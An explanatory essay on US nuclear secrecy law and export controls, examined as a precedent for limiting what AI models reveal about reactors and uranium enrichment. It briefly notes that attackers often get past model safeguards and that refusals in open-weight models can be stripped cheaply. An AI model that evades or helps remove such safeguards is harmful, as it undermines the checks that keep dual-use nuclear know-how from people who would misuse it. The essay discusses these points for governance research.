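# Nuclear secrecy law as a precedent for limiting what AI models reveal about reactors and uranium enrichment

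## What nuclear knowledge is at issue, and how could a model pass it on?

Governments use nuclear secrecy law to decide which facts about nuclear weapons, reactors and nuclear fuel may circulate freely. In the United States it dates from 1946, when Congress created Restricted Data, a legal category for information on nuclear weapons and on making and using the materials needed to build them. Groups of exporting states later drew up lists of nuclear equipment that their members may sell only under international safeguards. These rules mostly sort knowledge and technology by subject, and officials have had eighty years to learn where that approach works.

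A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, trains on a vast amount of public text and can answer questions about much of what that text covers, including reactor physics and uranium enrichment. The companies that build these models have begun to decide which nuclear questions their products should not answer. They have no settled rules for this, and the existing rules on nuclear secrecy are an obvious place to look for guidance.

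### Reactors, enrichment and the problem of material

A power reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in its fuel. When a neutron hits one of these atoms and splits it, the split releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators hold this chain reaction at a steady rate. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine to generate electricity.

Uranium is the usual fuel, but in its natural form it works poorly in most reactors. Only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, as the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy explains in *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Most advanced designs now in development call for higher levels, up to just under 20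 percent. Uranium above 20 percent is classed as highly enriched and is used mainly in naval propulsion, some research reactors and nuclear weapons.

So the same enrichment technology can supply a power station or a bomb, depending largely on how far the operator enriches the uranium. Reactors also have both civilian and military uses, because some of the uranium in their fuel turns into plutonium, the other main weapons material. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), a board of five advisers to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They concluded that treaties policed by inspectors alone would not give security, and they wanted an international agency to take over the dangerous activities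 itself.

US law calls plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium "special nuclear material." Specialists usually consider this material harder to obtain than a weapon design on paper. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), producing it takes large, visible plants or leaves detectable emissions, so governments and inspectors have long watched production both as a constraint on weapons programs and as a warning sign. Designing a weapon on paper requires no such plant, and the Livermore weapons laboratory once assigned three young physicists to find out how far outsiders could get with unclassified information, as Nautilus recounts in *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

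Barnard and colleagues judged that a country with all the theory would still face "a major program, surely lasting many years". The committee that forwarded their report estimated that the first disclosures it had in mind might save as much as one year for a nation otherwise able to build a weapon in five. The Soviet case fits that estimate reasonably well. Soviet scientists had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still had to build an entire nuclear industry, which took four years. That was slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, as Dennis (2013) notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

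Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, points out that cutting off the supply of material does not remove the need to watch the spread of expertise, because people with the right expertise can make more material. Knowledge is therefore most sensitive where it bears directly on making that scarce material, as enrichment knowledge does. Most reactor engineering concerns cooling, control and safety, and the plutonium in used fuel stays there until a separate chemical plant extracts it. A developer therefore has reason to be more careful with questions about enrichment than with questions about running a power station, although the two subjects share a good deal of physics and the same industry employs people in both.

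### Four kinds of knowledge

Subject is a crude guide to how sensitive a fact is, because facts about enrichment range from school textbook material to trade secrets. A more useful division is between basic science, general engineering, specific design or process detail, and tacit skill.

Basic science includes why some atoms split and others do not. This knowledge was never exclusively American, and the 1946 board acknowledged that competent scientists throughout the world knew the principal findings. General engineering covers how heat moves through a pipe, how pumps and instruments behave, and how a reactor responds when an operator changes something. Governments publish this material because they need people who can run the plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactor operators, has released banks of more than 4,000 examination questions, and the Department of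 Energy publishes the handbooks that candidates study.

Specific detail is the information that lets somebody reproduce a particular device or process. Secrecy has focused on this kind of information from the beginning. In December 1945 a committee of seven scientists, including the wartime heads of the Manhattan Project's major laboratories, advised the government on what to release. They recommended promptly publishing a large body of scientific fact and widely useful technical information, but withholding information that bore directly on making weapons or on designing and operating production plants.

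Carrigan, following the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and shared in a document, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into that form and perhaps nobody can. People learn tacit knowledge from one another or by their own trial and error. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired somebody who had worked there. The Livermore laboratory had access to all the written knowledge of its older rival, Los Alamos, but its first two weapons tests still failed, in part because its designers were trying out novel ideas.

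Dennis judges that missing skill makes a weapons program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, which gives other governments more time to respond, though he does not conclude that it stops one. He also observes that skill does not stay tacit forever. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

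Allison and Herzog think a language model may do some of what the machine did for PCR, because a model trained on open technical literature could coach less experienced staff. They cite a skeptic, Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs. They answer that general-purpose AI is now so common that most states will already have people who can use it. This reply is plausible, but it does little to test the idea. Their analysis is a simulation with starting values they chose themselves, and they describe it as a heuristic, not a prediction. How far a model can replace practical experience in this field is still conjecture.

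### How a model acquires knowledge and passes it on

Nobody enters facts into a language model one at a time. The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. In symbols, for a document with tokens t₁ to tₙ, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

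L(θ) = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

P is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A model that has learned to predict the next word of a physics textbook well has also learned a fair amount of physics. That physics is stored in the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, rather than in an entry that somebody could look up and delete.

Models encode frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) notes. An important idea usually appears more than once, first in the original paper and then in tutorials, blog posts and forum answers. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what these retellings contribute. They took 36 documents that were new to their models (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) and had another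 model rewrite each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. They then trained models on different mixtures, keeping the total amount of text equal.

In the run that most closely imitated ordinary training, a model trained on the original documents without the retellings correctly answered 37.2 percent of multiple-choice questions about stated facts. A model trained on the retellings without the originals scored 42.3 percent. On questions that required an inference, the scores were 42.1 and 50.9 percent, respectively. The model trained on retellings answered more questions correctly even though it was worse at completing sentences in the original wording. The gains are modest, and none of the documents concerned nuclear engineering. Even so, a developer who removes an original report from the training data but leaves its retellings should not expect the knowledge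 to disappear.

Models can also combine what they have read. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave a model thousands of statements about the distance between known cities and a place labeled only with a number. No single statement identified the place, but afterwards the model could often name it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns. In that study, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both models are now several generations old.

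A model can also draw on information outside its parameters. Many systems search a library or the internet while composing an answer, then explain what they find at whatever level the user asks for. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested how much this helps on 14 past fundamentals exams for US reactor operators. They used Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. As released, it answered 52 percent of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams, which require 80 percent. It still passed none when it could search the public handbooks. With both search and further training on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations, it passed eight.

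Some of the test questions closely resembled practice questions, which probably inflates the result, and the examination covers only fundamentals. The experiment still shows that outsiders with one workstation and public documents can substantially improve a model's knowledge of general reactor engineering after its developer has finished training it. This is good news for a utility that wants an assistant for its operators.

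### Where a developer can set a limit

A developer can limit the nuclear knowledge a model passes on at four points. It can remove chosen material from the training data before the model learns from it. It can train the model to decline certain requests. Once the model is in service, the developer can use a classifier, a separate program that labels each conversation as concerning or benign so that the company can block or review it. Anthropic has built one for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Finally, the developer can restrict who gets access to the model. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic held its Claude Mythos Preview model back from the public in April 2026 because the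 model could find and exploit software flaws.

These limits act on different things. Filtering the training data removes documents before anyone knows who will ask what. A classifier works on the actual conversation, so it can in principle treat a student's homework differently from a procurement plan. Access rules depend on knowing the customer, and practice is uneven. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogs the controls that AI companies document, finds that OpenAI recommends identity checks to the businesses that build on its models but leaves the checking to them. Developers usually combine several limits so that one may hold where another fails. This is sensible, since attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

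A developer can use all four limits only while the model stays on the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Whoever downloads it doesn't have to run the developer's classifier, and access rules have little effect once the file is public. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that users can remove them with little computing power. The remaining option is to limit the training data, because removing a model's refusals can't unlock what it never learned.

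Users can still try to teach a model what was left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data withstood extensive attempts to restore the missing knowledge, while *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that filtering was the reason. The reactor examination shows a more ordinary case, in which a user adds public material that the model had absorbed poorly. The choice of training data is therefore the only limit the developer reliably controls, and it doesn't stop users from trying to add knowledge later.

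Whoever sets a limit on what AI models reveal has to write down what it forbids. Officials have drawn and argued over such limits in nuclear law for decades, but mainly for people deciding whether a particular document could be released or a particular item exported. A model holds a blend of basic science, general engineering and publicly available specifics, learned from many retellings rather than kept as separate documents, and it can explain any of it on request. Can a developer use rules that classify specific content to decide what a model should withhold?

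## What does Restricted Data cover, and why is reactor engineering mostly open?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data by subject rather than by listing specific facts. The definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or moved into a related category. The Department of Energy repeats this definition in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that carries out the Act.

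Read literally, that sentence covers every nuclear power station in the United States, since each produces energy from special nuclear material. Yet students learn reactor engineering from ordinary textbooks, because officials long ago declassified almost all of it. To find out what is still secret, a developer has to look at what those officials released and how they decided.

### The line Congress could not draw

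Scientists were keeping nuclear findings to themselves before any law required it. In 1940, some in the United States withheld a paper on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's history of US classification, German researchers made similar measurements, got them wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. The withheld measurement was basic physics, but it also bore on how to build a reactor.

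Congress ran into the same overlap when it tried to write a law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". Basic information included theoretical knowledge and "all results capable of accomplishment", so someone could publish that a thing was possible but not how to do it. A witness, W. H. Davis, told the Senate committee that in practice science and know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion".

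Members of Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough to protect nuclear information, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on nuclear work in the United States and Canada. These worries helped persuade Congress to drop the distinction. The Act that became law on August 1, 1946 covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to produce power.

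The Act let the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, release data only if it found that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". This test was hard to meet because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The Commission's second director of classification found it difficult to conclude that any item met it, as Quist reports in *Security Classification of Information*, the history that includes the chapter.

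Congress could not draw the line between secret and open information, so in practice reviewers drew it. The committee of seven scientists that advised the Army in late 1945 had sorted the wartime project's topics into three groups: release now, perhaps release, or keep secret. They listed eight reasons for releasing information, including that people outside the project already substantially knew it, or that somebody could readily obtain it by theory or a minor experiment. They listed harm to military security, to the American position in international talks and to patents as reasons against release. They considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release, but decided that it did not belong.

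The Commission kept this policy when it took over in 1947 and issued guides based on it. By 1950, when its main principles did not settle a case, it asked whether release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. The Department of Energy, which later inherited the job, stated in the 1990s that officials had declassified all basic nuclear science by 1953. That is the Department's own assessment, and it depends on what it considers basic. Still, within about seven years, reviewers using lists of topics had released the science that Congress had been unable to define in a statute.

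### How reactor engineering became public

The 1946 Act rested on the assumption that helping another country build reactors would also help it build weapons. By 1953 that policy was under pressure. American companies wanted the data so they could build commercial power reactors, and in his Atoms for Peace speech that December, President Eisenhower proposed sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear energy with the rest of the world.

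Congress replaced the Act in August 1954 but left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged. If anything, the definition grew, because it now mentioned weapon design explicitly. The larger change was to the test for declassifying data. The Commission no longer had to find that publication would do no harm. It now had to declassify whatever it could publish without "undue risk", which let it accept a small risk for the sake of a large benefit.

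The 1946 Act had encouraged the spread of information to advance science, and the 1954 Act also added industrial progress and public understanding as reasons. These provisions are still in force in the U.S. Code, under *The Public Health and Welfare*, along with a duty to keep Restricted Data under continuous review. The same chapter lets the President authorize sharing data on civilian reactors with other nations under a formal agreement, but not data on weapon design.

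The Commission released reactor knowledge over about five years. In April 1955 it began to declassify most information on civilian reactors and set up access permits, which let companies with cleared staff use civilian data that was still secret. A new guide for reviewers followed in July. In December 1956 the Commission released much more, mainly so that industry could "design, construct and operate civilian power reactors" and the plants that process their fuel. Two months later it decided to release further reactor information, including some technology from military programs. According to the Department, all information on civilian nuclear power was open by 1959.

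Enrichment technology, unlike most reactor engineering, stayed classified. In 1960 the Commission adopted a classification guide for the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, after coordinating its policy with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. A full review of classification policy in 1966 and 1967 confirmed that centrifuges should stay secret, along with the older gaseous diffusion process and any other method that became practical for producing special nuclear material in quantity. Quist writes that by the end of 1972, the only programs still classified to any significant extent were nuclear weapons, the separation of isotopes that matter for weapons, and naval propulsion.

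The Commission controlled enrichment more strictly than reactors partly because enrichment produces weapons material directly. Commercial need probably mattered as well. A utility had to understand reactors to build and run one, but it could use fuel from the government's enrichment plants without knowing how they worked. Where industry did need enrichment knowledge, it pressed for release and sometimes got it. The European centrifuge consortium URENCO asked for looser rules in 1972, and two years later its three governments relaxed controls on part of the technology. The United States took a similar step in 1978 to reduce the cost of building a centrifuge plant in Ohio.

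Declassification went further than some officials later wanted. In 1960 the Commission released nearly all information on isolating and handling plutonium, which was useful to the power industry but also applies to separating plutonium for weapons. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that some data declassified between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries toward weapons more than expected, and cites India's 1974 nuclear explosion as one cause of the growing concern. The government had no power to reclassify what it had released, but in 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy limited authority to restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including some weapons facts that had once been Restricted Data.

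An AI developer should therefore be careful about assuming that declassified information is harmless. Much of the reactor literature is open because the government wanted a nuclear power industry and accepted some risk to get one.

### The test for new information

The Department issued the first version of its current rule, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in the late 1990s. Until then, neither the Department nor its predecessors had published regulations on how they classified nuclear information. The test for new information is in a part of the rule titled *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. RD is Restricted Data. FRD, or Formerly Restricted Data, covers the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name. TFNI covers foreign nuclear programs.

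Section 1045.70 sets a two-part test. The information must fall within the legal definition of Restricted Data, and its unauthorized release must be reasonably expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The first part concerns only subject matter, and nearly everything about nuclear energy would pass it, so the risk requirement is the main limit on what the test covers.

The Director of the Department's Office of Classification alone makes the decision, and must first check it against a list of forbidden motives. Nobody may classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Nobody may use classification to withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997), which proposed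 the rule, linked this last ban to a commitment to release environmental, safety and health information, including information on wartime radiation experiments on people. In 1947 and 1948, Atomic Energy Commission officials had told their classification staff not to release documents on those experiments, citing public opinion and possible lawsuits.

The Director next looks at a set of published presumptions about which areas are generally secret and which are generally open, and then weighs seven criteria:

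1. whether so many people know the information, or could readily work it out, that classifying it would make classification itself less credible;
2. whether publishing it would help others to counter US weapons or would otherwise endanger those weapons;
3. whether it would significantly help an adversary to develop nuclear weapons, produce the materials for them, or make other military use of nuclear energy;
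4. whether it would help terrorists to build a weapon, produce nuclear materials or use them in an attack;
5. whether publishing it would damage US foreign relations;
6. whether publishing it would benefit the public, taking account of debate, education and economic growth;
7. whether publishing it would make a government program cheaper or more acceptable to the public.

The rule does not weight or score these criteria. In 1997 the Department described the process as a qualitative comparison of the benefits of secrecy and of release. The Department of Energy (2018) added the newest criterion, on terrorism, when it rewrote the rule.

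Whether a fact is widely known is one of seven considerations, and the stated concern is that absurd secrets would discredit the system. A Director could in principle classify something that many specialists already know if the other criteria favored secrecy strongly enough. The rule is firmer for subjects the government has already declassified, where the Director may classify a new finding only if it has not spread widely in the open literature. The Department's example in 1997 was the reprocessing of used reactor fuel, which separates plutonium and uranium from waste. The established technology is open, but the Department could still classify a major breakthrough.

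If the analysis leaves significant doubt about the need to classify new information, the Director cannot classify it. In 1946, by contrast, an official needed to be satisfied that release would do no harm before allowing it.

### Sorting four headings under the presumptions

The presumptions are the part of the rule most like a list an AI developer could use. Section 1045.80 names six areas in which information is generally Restricted Data and fourteen in which it is generally open. "Generally" is defined as "as a rule, but not in every case," so anyone who wants a different result for a particular fact has to argue for it. Four general headings show how the lists work.

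| Heading | Presumption | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian power reactors | Open | Includes the nuclear fuel cycle, but not technologies for uranium enrichment |
| Theory of how a production process works | Open | Includes general descriptions of such processes |
| Critical steps or components in that process | Restricted Data | Concerns details |
| Features of naval reactors | Restricted Data | Only features that civilian power reactors neither share nor require |

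Civilian reactors are the simplest case because the presumption of openness covers the whole subject, from textbook material to detailed engineering. A developer that treated reactor engineering as forbidden by default would be stricter than the law has been since the 1950s.

The civilian reactor heading excludes enrichment, but not all information about enrichment is secret. Enrichment is a process for producing nuclear material, so it comes under the headings for production processes, where the theory and general description are open and the details of critical steps are secret. The two lists thus divide the subject by level of detail, much as McMahon's bill distinguished science from technique. This division works better than the bill's because it is only a presumption, and a trained person decides the hard cases.

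A reviewer has to know what civilian plants have in common, and what they require, before deciding whether a feature of a submarine's reactor is different. Presumably, less information about naval reactors stays secret if civilian designers adopt a feature that only the Navy once used.

The lists reflect past policy decisions as well as danger. Reprocessing technology is generally open if it does not reveal classified production rates or inventories, even though reprocessing yields plutonium. A list drawn up today purely to slow the spread of weapons might well group it with enrichment. The Department explained in 1997 that the presumptions "reflect classification decisions that have already been made". In the 1950s the government had decided that industry should have the technology for processing fuel, and anyone who reuses the lists adopts that decision too.

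### Guides and the people who use them

The headings in section 1045.80 don't define the line between a general description of an enrichment process and the details of a critical step. Reviewers find that line in a classification guide, which contains written instructions on whether specific facts are classified and at what level. The public cannot read these guides, because many are classified and agencies must limit the others to people with a need to know.

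In 1997 the Department said that only a few senior officials could decide whether information was classified, while hundreds or even thousands of employees and contractors used those decisions to review documents. Under the current rule, these reviewers, called derivative classifiers, may judge only documents in their own field and must base each decision on a guide, a bulletin or an existing document that marks which of its passages are classified. They train before they start and again every two years. The Department reviews its guides at least every five years to see whether the information in them still needs protection.

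Reviewers who find no guidance on a topic cannot decide for themselves. They ask an official in their agency, who may know of another guide. If that fails, the document goes to the Director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the Director applies the test for new information and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. Until then, everyone handles the document as Secret.

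People disagreed from the beginning about how much discretion reviewers should have. In 1946 the Army applied the first guide rigidly and refused to publish anything the guide did not list as unclassified. Several of the project's scientists objected that the committee had meant the guide to be broad and had left the details to expert reviewers. The scientists won, and the reviewer's judgment became an essential part of the process. The current rule gives reviewers less discretion on topics that no guide covers, though they still have to understand a document well enough to see which topic applies. In 1997 the Department decided not to let other agencies declassify documents, mainly because most of their staff lacked the technical knowledge or access to all the guides.

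Outsiders have few ways to check how this works. Any member of the public can propose in writing that the Department declassify something, but only people who already have access can formally challenge a classification. The original rule also required an annual report on decisions. The Department dropped that requirement in 2018, explaining that only one person had asked for the report since 1997.

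An AI company without access to the guides has only the headings. These are enough to establish that a model can explain how a power station works, or the general theory of enrichment, without approaching anything the government presumes secret. But the company couldn't use them to determine which sentence in a detailed answer about an enrichment plant revealed something secret.

### Born secret

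An executive order governs ordinary national security secrets. It covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and an official must decide to classify that information. The Atomic Energy Act also covers information outside the government's control and, on the usual reading, requires no such decision. Data that fit the Act's definition are Restricted Data from the moment they exist, whoever creates them. Officials call such information "born classified", and critics often call it "born secret".

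If a private citizen thinks of a weapon design and writes it on a napkin, the government could in principle claim the napkin, as Secrecy News pointed out in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). Without a security clearance, the citizen might also have no right to keep the idea in written form. The justification is that a nuclear discovery could be so important that control has to begin before any official has heard of it.

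In 1946, "born classified" was a fairly accurate description. The government had run the wartime project and then owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, so nearly all nuclear information came from a secret program. The description became less accurate once private companies entered the field. It is also an interpretation. The Act doesn't contain the phrase and never directly calls Restricted Data classified, but readers infer that it is from the provisions on *declassifying* such data.

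The government has made an exception for new methods of separating isotopes, other than gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. Under procedures dating from 1967 and 1972, researchers could work on these methods openly. Restrictions began when a method showed a reasonable potential to yield practical quantities of special nuclear material, a stage that *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls the information's "adolescence".

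Part 1045 is hard to reconcile with the born secret doctrine. One of its definitions presumes that new information within the statutory definition is classified until the Director makes an initial determination, which is a milder form of the doctrine. Yet section 1045.70 forbids the Director to classify anything when there is significant doubt. If the Act has already made the information secret, it is unclear what the Director has left to decide. The same chapter raises this objection to the original rule and expresses doubt that the Act allows officials so much discretion. In 1997 the Department conceded part of the point, saying that its procedure "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the concept and that abolishing it would require amending the Act.

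### Information the government never owned

The conflict is sharpest over information that private people develop without a government contract. Under section 1045.90, the Department may classify such information as Restricted Data, but only by a written decision of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. Neither may delegate that decision, and the Department must announce it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details. The Department introduced these limits in 1998 after public interest groups criticized the idea of classifying privately developed information at all.

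If the born secret reading is correct, a private discovery is already Restricted Data, and the Secretary's written decision only acknowledges it. The rule then limits how officials may act without changing the status of the information. On the other reading, private information stays unrestricted until the Secretary signs. Section 1045.90 favors this second reading because it refers to the Department *classifying* the information and specifies how that "may only be done". But a regulation cannot repeal a statute, and the Department has said that the born secret concept survives. A private researcher can therefore expect a signed decision and a public notice before the Department formally classifies the work, but the law may already have imposed duties before then.

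Congress could settle whether the Department can classify privately generated information. A working group that the Department set up in 1990 recommended amending the Act to remove such information from Restricted Data altogether. Under the current rule, the Department can still classify it.

For most of the Act's history, officials asked private parties to cooperate rather than taking them to court. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuge enrichment, which they had begun under access permits, and all four agreed. Quist's history, which runs to about 2002, records only one case in which the government went to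 court to control Restricted Data held by an unwilling private party. In that case, the government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

The government first used the written-decision rule on a laser enrichment process. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing the process, called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX), since 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. On June 26, 2001, the Federal Register (2001) carried a notice that the Secretary of Energy had decided to classify "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. Secrecy News reported that this was the first time in more than twenty years that the government had used the Act to classify private information.

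Nine years had passed since the work began, which is consistent with the older practice of leaving a new separation method open until it shows promise, although the notice gives no reason for the timing. A Department official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it, so we can infer little from the decision about what would happen if an owner refused.

No other determination of this kind is publicly known. The rule requires a notice each time, so the lack of a second notice is reasonable evidence that the Department has not used the power again. It may have had few occasions to. In 2018 the Department said that very few private entities had access to Restricted Data, and those it mentioned were holders of access permits and firms working on isotope separation.

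The SILEX notice is two short paragraphs. It names the companies, the process and the legal authority, but doesn't specify which parts of the process are secret. Someone outside the program who wanted to write about laser enrichment would learn from it that a restriction exists, but not what it covers.

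## What do the Zangger trigger list and other export rules control?

Governments classify information to limit who may know it, but they also use export controls to decide which goods and what kinds of help may go abroad. These controls cover a great deal that is not classified. The Zangger Committee's trigger list, an early example, names materials and equipment and does not classify information. Controls on know-how come from another group of governments and from national law. American controls on know-how cover much of the reactor engineering that the Atomic Energy Commission declassified in the 1950s.

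### How a listed export triggers safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows trade in civilian nuclear technology, subject to a condition. Under Article III, paragraph 2, a member may supply uranium, plutonium and other nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect diversion to weapons. The nuclear material involved must also be under safeguards when a member supplies equipment or materials "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, the treaty's term for plutonium and enriched uranium.

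The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared". Exporters had a commercial reason to want a shared definition, since a company in a strict country could lose a sale to a competitor in a lax one. Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. The Zangger Committee's *History* recounts that they settled the main points in 1972 in two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. The IAEA circulated these to its members in September 1974 as INFCIRC/209.

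The Zangger Committee's decisions are not legally binding. Each member declares that it will apply them through its own export laws, and the members change the list only by consensus. The Committee now has 39 members, including all the nuclear weapon states, and describes itself as the "faithful interpreter" of the treaty paragraph.

Suppose a company wants to sell a reactor vessel to a state that has no nuclear weapons. The vessel is on the Zangger trigger list, so the company's government should allow the sale only on three conditions. Nobody may divert the nuclear material used or produced in the reactor to nuclear explosives. That material must be under IAEA safeguards. And the buyer may not re-export the vessel to another state without nuclear weapons unless that state accepts safeguards too. These conditions apply regardless of what the buyer already knows about reactor vessels. The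 list is called a trigger list because the sale "triggers" the safeguards.

An annex defines the listed equipment in some detail, and the Committee has revised it several times as technology changed. A closely related list, used by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, defines a reactor by function, as whatever sits inside the vessel or attaches directly to it, controls the power level, or normally holds or touches the main coolant. A heat exchanger built for the main coolant circuit is on the list, but one built for the emergency cooling system is not, although an engineer might use similar physics to design both. Graphite has many uses outside reactors, so the exporting government decides whether a shipment is meant for a reactor.

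A chatbot can describe a reactor vessel but can't ship one. The Zangger list therefore does not, by itself, reach anything a model writes.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group adds know-how

According to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate group of exporting governments, agreed on its first guidelines in 1977 and had the IAEA publish them in 1978. The guidelines also used a trigger list, and they added controls on technology. The IAEA circulated the 2016 revision on behalf of 48 governments as *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea*. The revision calls for as much scrutiny of technology "directly associated" with a listed item as of the item itself, as far as national law permits.

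The guidelines define technology as "specific information required for" the development, production or use of a listed item. Each of these three words covers a stage in the item's life:

- Development means everything before production, including design research, prototypes and layouts.
- Production runs from construction and manufacture through assembly to testing.
- Use means operation, installation, maintenance and repair.

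The information may be technical data, such as blueprints, formulas and manuals, or technical assistance, which includes instruction, training and consulting. An engineer can therefore transfer technology by explaining a repair over the telephone as well as by mailing the drawings.

The controls do not apply to basic scientific research or to technology "in the public domain". The guidelines define basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than for a specific practical aim. Technology is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restricting its further circulation. A copyright notice does not count as a restriction, so a textbook on sale in any bookshop is in the public domain for this purpose.

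The words "specific" and "required" probably exclude much more. A general account of why reactors need cooling would hardly count as specific information required to build one, even if it had never been published. This is an interpretation of the definition, and the guidelines give no examples.

The rules for enrichment are stricter. Suppliers should sell enrichment plants or technology only to states that meet a list of conditions, including full compliance with the treaty. For established enrichment methods, they should also avoid, as far as practicable, sharing how to design and manufacture the equipment, and seek terms that prevent the buyer from copying the plant. The buyer still receives what its regulators and operators need for safety, so a state could own and run an enrichment plant without learning from the supplier how to build another. US classification rules make a similar distinction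 for production processes.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group later added a dual-use list for equipment, materials, software and technology that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Both sets of guidelines mention software, but the trigger-list guidelines control only software "especially designed or prepared" for work on a listed item. A general-purpose AI model does not fit that description, though a model trained specifically to design reactor components might.

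### Part 810 and American reactor know-how

The Group's guidelines take effect only when governments write them into national law. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Nexus*, three agencies divide this work in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and materials, the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods, and the Department of Energy controls nuclear assistance to foreigners. Such assistance is the closest match to what a chatbot does, and it is regulated under Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

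Part 810 rests on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material outside the United States without the Secretary of Energy's authorization. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the first comprehensive revision of the rule since 1986, applies this ban to unclassified technology and assistance. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that power reactors are covered because their used fuel contains plutonium. An American company still needs permission to share its unpublished reactor know-how abroad, even though reactor engineering has been declassified.

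The rule covers technology for reactors, fuel fabrication, enrichment, heavy water production and reprocessing, but not uranium mining or most work on fusion. Within a power station, it covers roughly the nuclear part of the plant. That includes the steam generator of a pressurized water reactor but not the turbine generator that turns steam into electricity, even in a boiling water reactor, where the steam comes straight from the reactor's coolant.

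Permission comes in two forms. A general authorization lets a company share reactor technology with countries on an approved list without applying first, though it must report to the Department within 30 days of starting. For example, a US firm can give a French company a commercial reactor design under a general authorization. For other countries, the firm usually needs a specific authorization, which the Secretary grants case by case after consulting other agencies and obtaining the State Department's concurrence. Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology need specific authorization for every country, including France.

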